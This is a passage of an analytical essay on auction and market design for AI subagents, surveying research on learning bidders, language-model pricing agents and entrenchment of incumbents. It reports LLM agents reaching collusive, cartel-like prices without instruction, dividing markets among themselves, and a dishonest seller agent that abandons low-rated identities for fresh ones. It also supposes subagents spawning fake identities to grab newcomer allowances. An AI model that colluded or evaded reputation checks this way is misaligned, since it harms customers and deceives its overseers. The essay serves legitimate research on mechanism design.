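*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied bidders of unequal strength. The bidders use algorithms that minimise regret, the difference between what a bidder earned and what it would have earned by making the single best bid every time.

In a second-price auction between bidders with values of 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder learned to win every time but paid less than 0.5 on average. The weaker bidder earns nothing whatever it bids, so learning doesn't push its bids up to its full value, and they end up spread between 0 and 0.5.

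This failure to learn can put the wrong bidder in control. Suppose control is worth 0.4 to the weaker bidder and 0.5 to the stronger one. If both bidders' algorithms have the correct values, the weaker bidder always loses. But if the weaker bidder's algorithm is told that control is worth 1, it learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. After repeated losses, the stronger bidder's algorithm stops bidding high enough to make those wins expensive, so the weaker bidder pays less than 0.4 on average and makes a profit.

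This is a form of entrenchment, unlike low bids shared between equals, because the weaker bidder stays in control after its high bids have taught a better one to stop competing. In Chang and colleagues' example of a subagent that keeps control without paying, the better bidder was already bidding 0, whereas here it learns to bid low. An internal market has no user to exaggerate a subagent's value, but it could still favour a subagent that happened to overestimate its own worth.

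First-price auctions removed the incentive to exaggerate. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that for a broad class of these algorithms, if bidding settles into a stable pattern, the stronger bidder wins and pays about what control is worth to the weaker bidder. But when two advertising slots were for sale instead of one item, users again gained by exaggerating, even in a first-price auction. The seller received 46% of the total value if users were honest, but only 11% if they each chose the report that served them best.

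These results conflict less with Banchio and Skrzypacz's than they first appear to. Kolumbus and Nisan's main algorithm learns from what every possible bid would have earned, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders also competed when they had that information. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's second-price auctions, both bidders valued the item equally, so neither became a permanent loser.

Bidders can bid low without having learned to collude. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, let two owners choose how much risk their bidding agents would take in first-price auctions. In equilibrium, both chose risk-seeking agents, which bid low and accept a smaller chance of winning. Their bids were below the equilibrium of a single auction between agents that maximise expected profit.

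### Language models that keep prices high

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the long training Q-learners need in a particular market is one of the main obstacles to their colluding, and that language models can set prices without it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with agents based on GPT-4, now an old model. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they had no instructions to collude and no way to message each other.

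Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. The agents seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. A language model can have learned to avoid price wars from its training data, whereas a Q-learner would have to go through many of them first. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions, where the agents bid low.

Language models can also avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could each produce several goods divided the goods among themselves. In an internal market, such a split could be hard to tell from a useful division of labour, because each auction's winner would look like a specialist without a serious rival.

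More recent models have also fixed prices. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports that leading models formed what amounted to price cartels and exploited monopolies in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest in which language models run competing vending businesses.

### Price wars that left one seller

In their own experiments, Karten and colleagues mostly saw the opposite of collusion. Five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one product for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost $1, and about 30 customers a day each compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. With three firms visible to each customer, the results were:

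| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Once most had failed, the survivor raised its price to more than three times the cost. The GPT firms behaved similarly, while the Claude firms kept prices steady from the start. These results come from only three runs per model, but the differences are large.

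The outcome resembles a successful predatory price war, but there is no evidence that any firm was trying to bankrupt its rivals. The survivor kept its monopoly because bankrupt firms could not return and no new ones could enter. The rules also made survival difficult, since each firm paid $2 a day in overhead and a daily tax of 5% on its cash. A firm that started with $500 and sold nothing would be bankrupt in about 51 days. In a market without entry, a tax on wealth can help create a monopoly, even though it is meant to keep incumbents from hoarding cash.

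More intense competition made the failures worse. When customers compared five firms instead of three, at least 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when Karten and colleagues instructed all five to keep their prices above cost. The same instruction worked much better when customers compared only three firms, cutting bankruptcies among the Gemini firms from 87% to 7%.

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning to keep the market stable. During training, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%. Survival among untrained competitors also rose, from 0% to 68%.

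The price settled near $2, twice the unit cost. If five firms share 30 sales a day equally, a price of about $1.33 covers their costs before the tax on cash. The training therefore taught firms to survive partly by not undercutting one another, which is close to what antitrust authorities try to prevent. In an internal market, the same training could leave incumbents with an economic rent and earlier subagents underpaid.

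### Sellers that change identity

A market can remove a bad subagent only if it cannot come back under another name. Karten and colleagues tested this in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers for 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled several of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When an identity's share of positive ratings fell below 30%, the agent dropped it and started a new one with a rating of 80%.

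When three of the twelve identities were dishonest, buyers kept the dishonest agent's share of revenue below 5%. When nine were, its share rose to between 10% and 17%, depending on which model ran the buyers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest identities' ratings fell to 40% or 50%, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently.

Instructing buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's rating cut the dishonest share by about 30% when half the identities were dishonest. Training raised the share of dishonest sellers that the Qwen model detected only from 88% to 92%.

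Rules that protect newcomers are especially vulnerable to incumbents that can create new identities. Suppose each new subagent receives an allowance of 10 and one guaranteed turn. An incumbent that can create subagents could enter under ten new names and collect a total allowance of 100 and ten guaranteed turns. It could use the money to outbid real newcomers, or use the turns to keep them from practising. Bankruptcy would not stop it, because it could replace each bankrupt identity with a new one that has a fresh allowance.

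A designer can check which program and parameters each name refers to. This would catch exact copies, but not a copy with slightly different instructions. Making parents pay for their offspring, as Baum and Durdanovic did, removes the free money without requiring the designer to identify every copy. Starting each newcomer with a low rating would also make changing names less attractive, but it would hurt honest newcomers.

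### Why a cartel would want to keep newcomers out

Most of these experiments are about collusion, which does not by itself entrench anyone. The two fetchers that each bid 2.4 for a parcel worth 10 may be equally good, and neither is doing anything to keep out a third. Their low bids even make entry more attractive, because a newcomer could bid 2.5 and make 7.5.

But collusion gives the fetchers a profit to protect, which averages 3.8 each per auction. If a third fetcher joined them at the same low bid, each would make only about 2.5, so each would gain by spending up to 1.3 per auction to keep it out. If the newcomer competed until bids reached 10, each would lose the whole 3.8. If bids had been at 10 from the start, they would have had no profit to lose to an equally good newcomer.

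None of the auction experiments described here tested whether learners would act on this incentive, because the same bidders took part throughout. A direct test would let some subagents learn to bid low together, then introduce a newcomer that could do the job equally well. If the incumbents raised their bids no higher than control was worth to them, they would be competing again. If they bid more than that until the newcomer ran out of money, then returned to bidding 2.4, they would have learned deterrence.

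## One contest worked under different market rules

How much an incumbent will pay to keep an entrant out depends on what it can earn afterwards, which depends on the market's rules. In a small contest with invented numbers, an incumbent subagent produces 6 in every round it controls. An entrant produces 4 in its first round of control, while it learns the job, and 8 in every later round it controls. The market sells control of each round by second-price auction, and the winner's payment leaves the market. Neither subagent discounts the future, and both know all the numbers, including how many rounds are left.

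If two rounds are left, either subagent would produce 12 in total. If three are left, the entrant would produce 20 and the incumbent 18. A designer who wants the most output should therefore give the entrant control whenever three or more rounds remain. With ten rounds left, keeping the incumbent reduces total output by 16.

Economists call this kind of improvement learning by doing. For example, *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) estimates a model of US rocket launches in which past launches can make rockets cheaper and more reliable. An experienced company then has an advantage that a newcomer can match only by winning launches of its own.

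### Bidders that consider only the current round

Suppose each subagent bids what it would produce in the coming round. The incumbent bids 6 and the entrant bids 4, so the incumbent wins at a price of 4 and keeps 2. The next auction is the same, so the entrant never gets a turn, no matter how many rounds remain. The bidders' myopia keeps the entrant out as effectively as deterrence would, although the incumbent is not entrenched in the strict sense because it has done nothing to make itself harder to replace.

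In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) studied two sellers whose costs fall as they sell more. In their model, if the sellers care little enough about the future, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chance grows with its lead. The same happens if they care enough about the future, so caring about the future does not by itself prevent dominance.

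A short-sighted buyer can also favour the leader. Lewis and Yildirim (2002), in *Managing Dynamic Competition*, modelled purchases by the US Department of Defense, whose procurement managers stay for about two years on programmes that last ten to twenty. A manager who cares only about the current price is more likely to choose the experienced supplier than a manager who must also buy in later years. In their model, choosing the leader at least speeds up learning, because the leader is still improving. In the contest above, the incumbent has nothing left to learn, so choosing it every time only wastes the entrant's potential.

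Something similar happens inside mixture-of-experts networks, where a router sends each input to a few of many small networks, called experts. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that random differences at the start of training lead the router to favour some experts. Training then improves those experts further, while others may receive no training signal. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) uses a simplified router with two experts to show how this feedback alone could lock in a lopsided split. The experts do not bid or plan, so the favoured ones gain their advantage through learning by doing, without deterring rivals.

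The usual remedy is to penalise the network during training for using its experts unevenly. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) notes that a strong penalty can slow training or limit the quality of the result. Giving neglected subagents more turns would also have a drawback, since the entrant in the contest produces 2 less than the incumbent while it learns.

### Bidders that plan to the last round

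Now suppose both subagents care about their total profit. Each bids exactly what winning would add to that total, which rules out bluffs such as bidding 100 for something worth 1. Once the entrant has learned the job, it bids 8 against the incumbent's 6, pays 6 and makes 2 in every remaining round. The incumbent makes nothing more. Working backwards from the last round gives the bids before the entrant has had its first turn:

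| Rounds left | Entrant bids | Incumbent bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | Incumbent wins and pays 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | Incumbent wins and pays 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Tie at a price of 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | Entrant wins and pays 6 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 6 | Entrant wins and pays 6 |

In the last round the entrant has no time to use what it learns, so the incumbent wins and makes a profit of 2. With two rounds left, the entrant will bid 6, because winning would bring it 4 now and a profit of 2 in the last round. The incumbent will bid 8, which is its output of 6 plus the last-round profit of 2 it would lose if the entrant learned the job.

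With three rounds left, the entrant can expect two profitable rounds later, so it also bids 8. If the incumbent wins the tie, it pays 8 for an output of 6. It loses 2 in this round, breaks even in the next and makes 2 in the last, while the system produces 18 over the three rounds instead of 20. The incumbent bids the extra 2 to deter the entrant, which is the logic of Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emptive patents.

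With four rounds left, the incumbent bids only 6 because winning would take it into the three-round contest, from which it expects no profit. To take control, the entrant needs one more round left than it should. With five or more rounds left, the entrant bids 8 instead of 10 because losing would delay its entry by only a round, but 8 is still enough to win.

### Separating learning from blocking

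Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) separate these motives in *The Economics of Predation*, which models a market where two firms learn by selling. A firm may cut its price to gain experience (the advantage-building motive) or to stop its rival from gaining experience (the advantage-denying motive). A low price in their model corresponds to a high bid in the contest. When the entrant bids 8 with three rounds left, the 4 above its current output is advantage-building, and the incumbent's extra 2 is advantage-denying.

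In their main example, a firm's first unit costs 10 to make, and the cost falls by a quarter each time its experience doubles, up to a limit. The same costs and demand allow very different outcomes, depending on what the firms expect:

- In an aggressive equilibrium, both start with a price of −34.78, which means paying the customer to take the product. The winner of that sale then charges less than 1 while its rival has a 22% chance of leaving in each period. Once the rival has gone, the price rises to about 8.6.
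- In an accommodative equilibrium, both start at 5.05 and stay in the market, and the price settles at 5.24.

The researchers then calculated what would happen if firms had to ignore some of these motives. They averaged the results over a range of learning rates and degrees of difference between the products:

| Motives the firms consider | Long-run price | Value to customers over time |
|---|---|---|
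| All of them | 6.71 | 123.6 |
| All except advantage-denying | 5.89 | 121.3 |
| Current profit only | 5.92 | 70.0 |

Removing only the blocking motive lowered long-run prices at a small cost to customers, who lost some of the early bargains. Removing every long-term motive lowered prices by about the same amount, but cost customers far more because firms no longer had a reason to sell cheaply while they learned.

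Both rules have close equivalents in the contest. If no subagent may bid more than it will produce in the current round, the entrant can bid only 4 and never gets control, so a rule that seems to forbid predatory bidding would protect the incumbent. If the designer instead limits only the incumbent, to a bid of 6, the entrant wins from three rounds onward. Setting that limit is easy when the incumbent has a stable record of producing 6. It would be much harder if the incumbent were still learning, because the designer would have to work out how much of a high bid was an investment in its own skill.

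### Duplicates of the incumbent and the entrant

Adding a duplicate of the incumbent achieves the same result without anyone judging motives. Two incumbents that each produce 6 will bid the price up to 6, so neither makes a profit in any round. Neither will bid more than 6, because it has no later profit to protect. With three rounds left, the entrant wins at 6 and loses 2 while it learns, then makes 2 in each of the last two rounds, for a total profit of 2.

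Besanko and colleagues modelled only two firms, but they note that free riding might also weaken blocking if there were more firms, as it can in a price war among several airlines. In the contest, the duplicate removes the profit itself, which is more reliable than counting on each of two incumbents to leave the fighting to the other.

Duplicating the entrant as well can undo this. Suppose both copies learn whenever one of them gets a turn, as they might if they shared parameters. After the first turn, both can produce 8, and their bidding pushes the price to 8, which leaves no profit. The copy that took the first turn paid 6 for an output of 4, so it never recovers its loss of 2. Neither copy will therefore bid more than 4, and the incumbents keep control even with a thousand rounds left. If subagents have to bear the losses they make while learning, this is a serious problem for Chang and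 colleagues' design, where duplicates usually share parameters.

The result changes if each copy learns only from its own turns. With ten rounds left, the first copy to learn the job can produce 4 now and earn 2 in each of the next nine rounds, so both copies will bid up to 22 for the first turn. The other copy won't pay to learn later, because two trained copies would compete away each other's profit. Entry again happens from three rounds onward, but the winner pays its whole future profit in advance. Besanko and colleagues' opening price of −34.78 came from the same kind of race. Cabral and Riordan likewise found that when a longer lead makes the next sale more likely, learning leaves the firms worse off even though society gains.

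Lewis and Yildirim asked whether a buyer should make its suppliers share what they learn. Sharing spreads knowledge faster, but suppliers bid less aggressively for experience that their rivals will also receive. In their model, the buyer prefers sharing only if one supplier starts far enough ahead, although sharing always increases the total value produced. The contest is less favourable to sharing because the incumbents have nothing left to learn. In the contest, someone also has to choose to train the entrant, whereas in their model each purchase adds to some supplier's experience until there is nothing left to learn.

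### When the next buyer receives the improvement

So far, the improvement has been the entrant's own skill. Suppose instead that the entrant uses its first round to organise a shared store of notes, after which any subagent in control can produce 8. Each buyer now pays the previous holder, as in the delivery robot auction, and both subagents have duplicates.

With three rounds left, the entrant can produce 4 and then sell control for 16, so it bids 20. Control will sell for 16 because the next holder can produce 8 and sell the last round for 8. An incumbent would produce 6 and sell control of the disorganised notes for 12, so it bids 18. The entrant wins, pays 20 and gets all of it back. No agent has to look beyond the next sale, and duplicates do no harm because the next buyer, whoever it is, pays for the improvement.

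Whether an investment can pass to a successor also matters in ordinary procurement. In *Repeated Auctions of Incentive Contracts, Investment and Bidding Parity*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied a buyer that can replace its supplier after the supplier has invested, and concluded that the gains from having a second source are smaller than one might hope. In the contest, selling the improvement works less well if bidders underrate it. If they value the organised notes at 13 instead of 16, the entrant bids only 17 and loses to the incumbent's 18.

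### Entrants that cannot afford to learn

The earlier results also assume that the entrant can pay its bid. In the contest where the skill belongs to the entrant, entering with ten rounds left would earn it a total profit of 16. But if bids cannot exceed the bidder's wealth, an entrant with only 5 cannot outbid an incumbent that offers 6, and it cannot borrow against its later profit.

Even a balance of 7 is too small. The entrant could buy its first turn for 6, but after producing 4 it would have only 5 left, and the incumbent would outbid it just as the entrant became the better choice. The entrant needs more than 8 to pay for two turns in a row.

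A second-price auction also lets the incumbent drain a poor rival's budget. Suppose the entrant has 8.5 and bids all of it. If the incumbent bids 7 instead of 6, the entrant wins but pays 7 and ends the round with 5.5, too little to win the next one. The incumbent pays nothing because it loses the auction. The entrant can protect itself by bidding no more than 6.5, but then the incumbent can keep it out for a while at a loss of only 0.5 a round.

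Allowances would let the entrant save enough over time, but it would be faster for the designer to subsidize its training. If the designer adds slightly more than 2 to the entrant's first bid, even one-round bidders will give it a turn, and after that it wins without help. However, it is hard to know which entrants to support. If only one in ten learns to produce 8 and the others never produce more than 4, a trial loses 2 in output and adds an average of 0.2 to each later round, so it is worthwhile only if at least twelve rounds remain.

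Buyers sometimes help weaker suppliers in this way. In a classroom experiment by Lewis and Yildirim, MBA students acted as three sellers whose costs fell with each sale, and another group acted as the buyer. In a typical session, the buyer twice chose a more expensive seller to let it catch up, but one seller still gained enough of an advantage to take over. In Lewis and Yildirim's model, a buyer that values the future as much as the present gives both suppliers an equal chance, regardless of their experience. With moderate discounting and large gains from learning, the buyer may eventually rely on a single supplier. In one numerical example, the winner of the first sale has a 99.6% chance of winning the second.

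Buyers may need only a modest interest in the future to prevent a monopoly. *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers* (Sweeting, Jia and colleagues, 2022) added buyers who care about later competition to Besanko and colleagues' model. In its main example, the equilibria that could end in monopoly disappeared once each buyer expected to receive 15% of all buyers' future gains. Such buyers will pay a little more to keep a second seller in the market, and one sale may be enough to stop that seller from ever wanting to leave. Total value tended to rise, but buyers could end up worse off because the sellers competed less hard. The designer of an internal market already cares about all the later rounds, but an auction that compares only current output doesn't account for them.

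### How the rules compare

The table shows the results of the contest. The rows on allowances and self-assessed taxes draw on the earlier discussions of those rules. The designer pays the first-turn subsidy only when at least three rounds remain.

| Market rule | Profit from blocking | Chance for entrants | Reward for investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders consider only the current round | None | None | None |
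| Bidders plan to the last round | 2, earned in the last round | From four rounds; tie at three | Entrant makes 2 a round once trained |
| No bid may exceed current output | None | None | None |
| Incumbent may not bid above its usual output | None | From three rounds | Entrant makes 2 a round once trained |
| Duplicate incumbent | None | From three rounds | Entrant makes 2 a round once trained |
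| Both duplicated, copies share learning | None | None | None |
| Both duplicated, copies learn separately | None for the incumbents | From three rounds | Entrants bid it away in advance |
| Improvement sold with control | None | From three rounds, even with one-step bidders | Next buyer pays for it |
| Bids capped at wealth | High if the entrant is poor | None with a balance below 6 | Lost if the entrant cannot afford a second turn |
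| Allowances | Falls as entrants save | Improves with time | Little change |
| Subsidy for a first turn | Too small to cover the cost of blocking | From three rounds | Designer covers the cost of learning |
| Self-assessed tax on long contracts | Lower, because a displaced incumbent receives its named price | Better if the entrant can pay that price | Falls as the tax rises |
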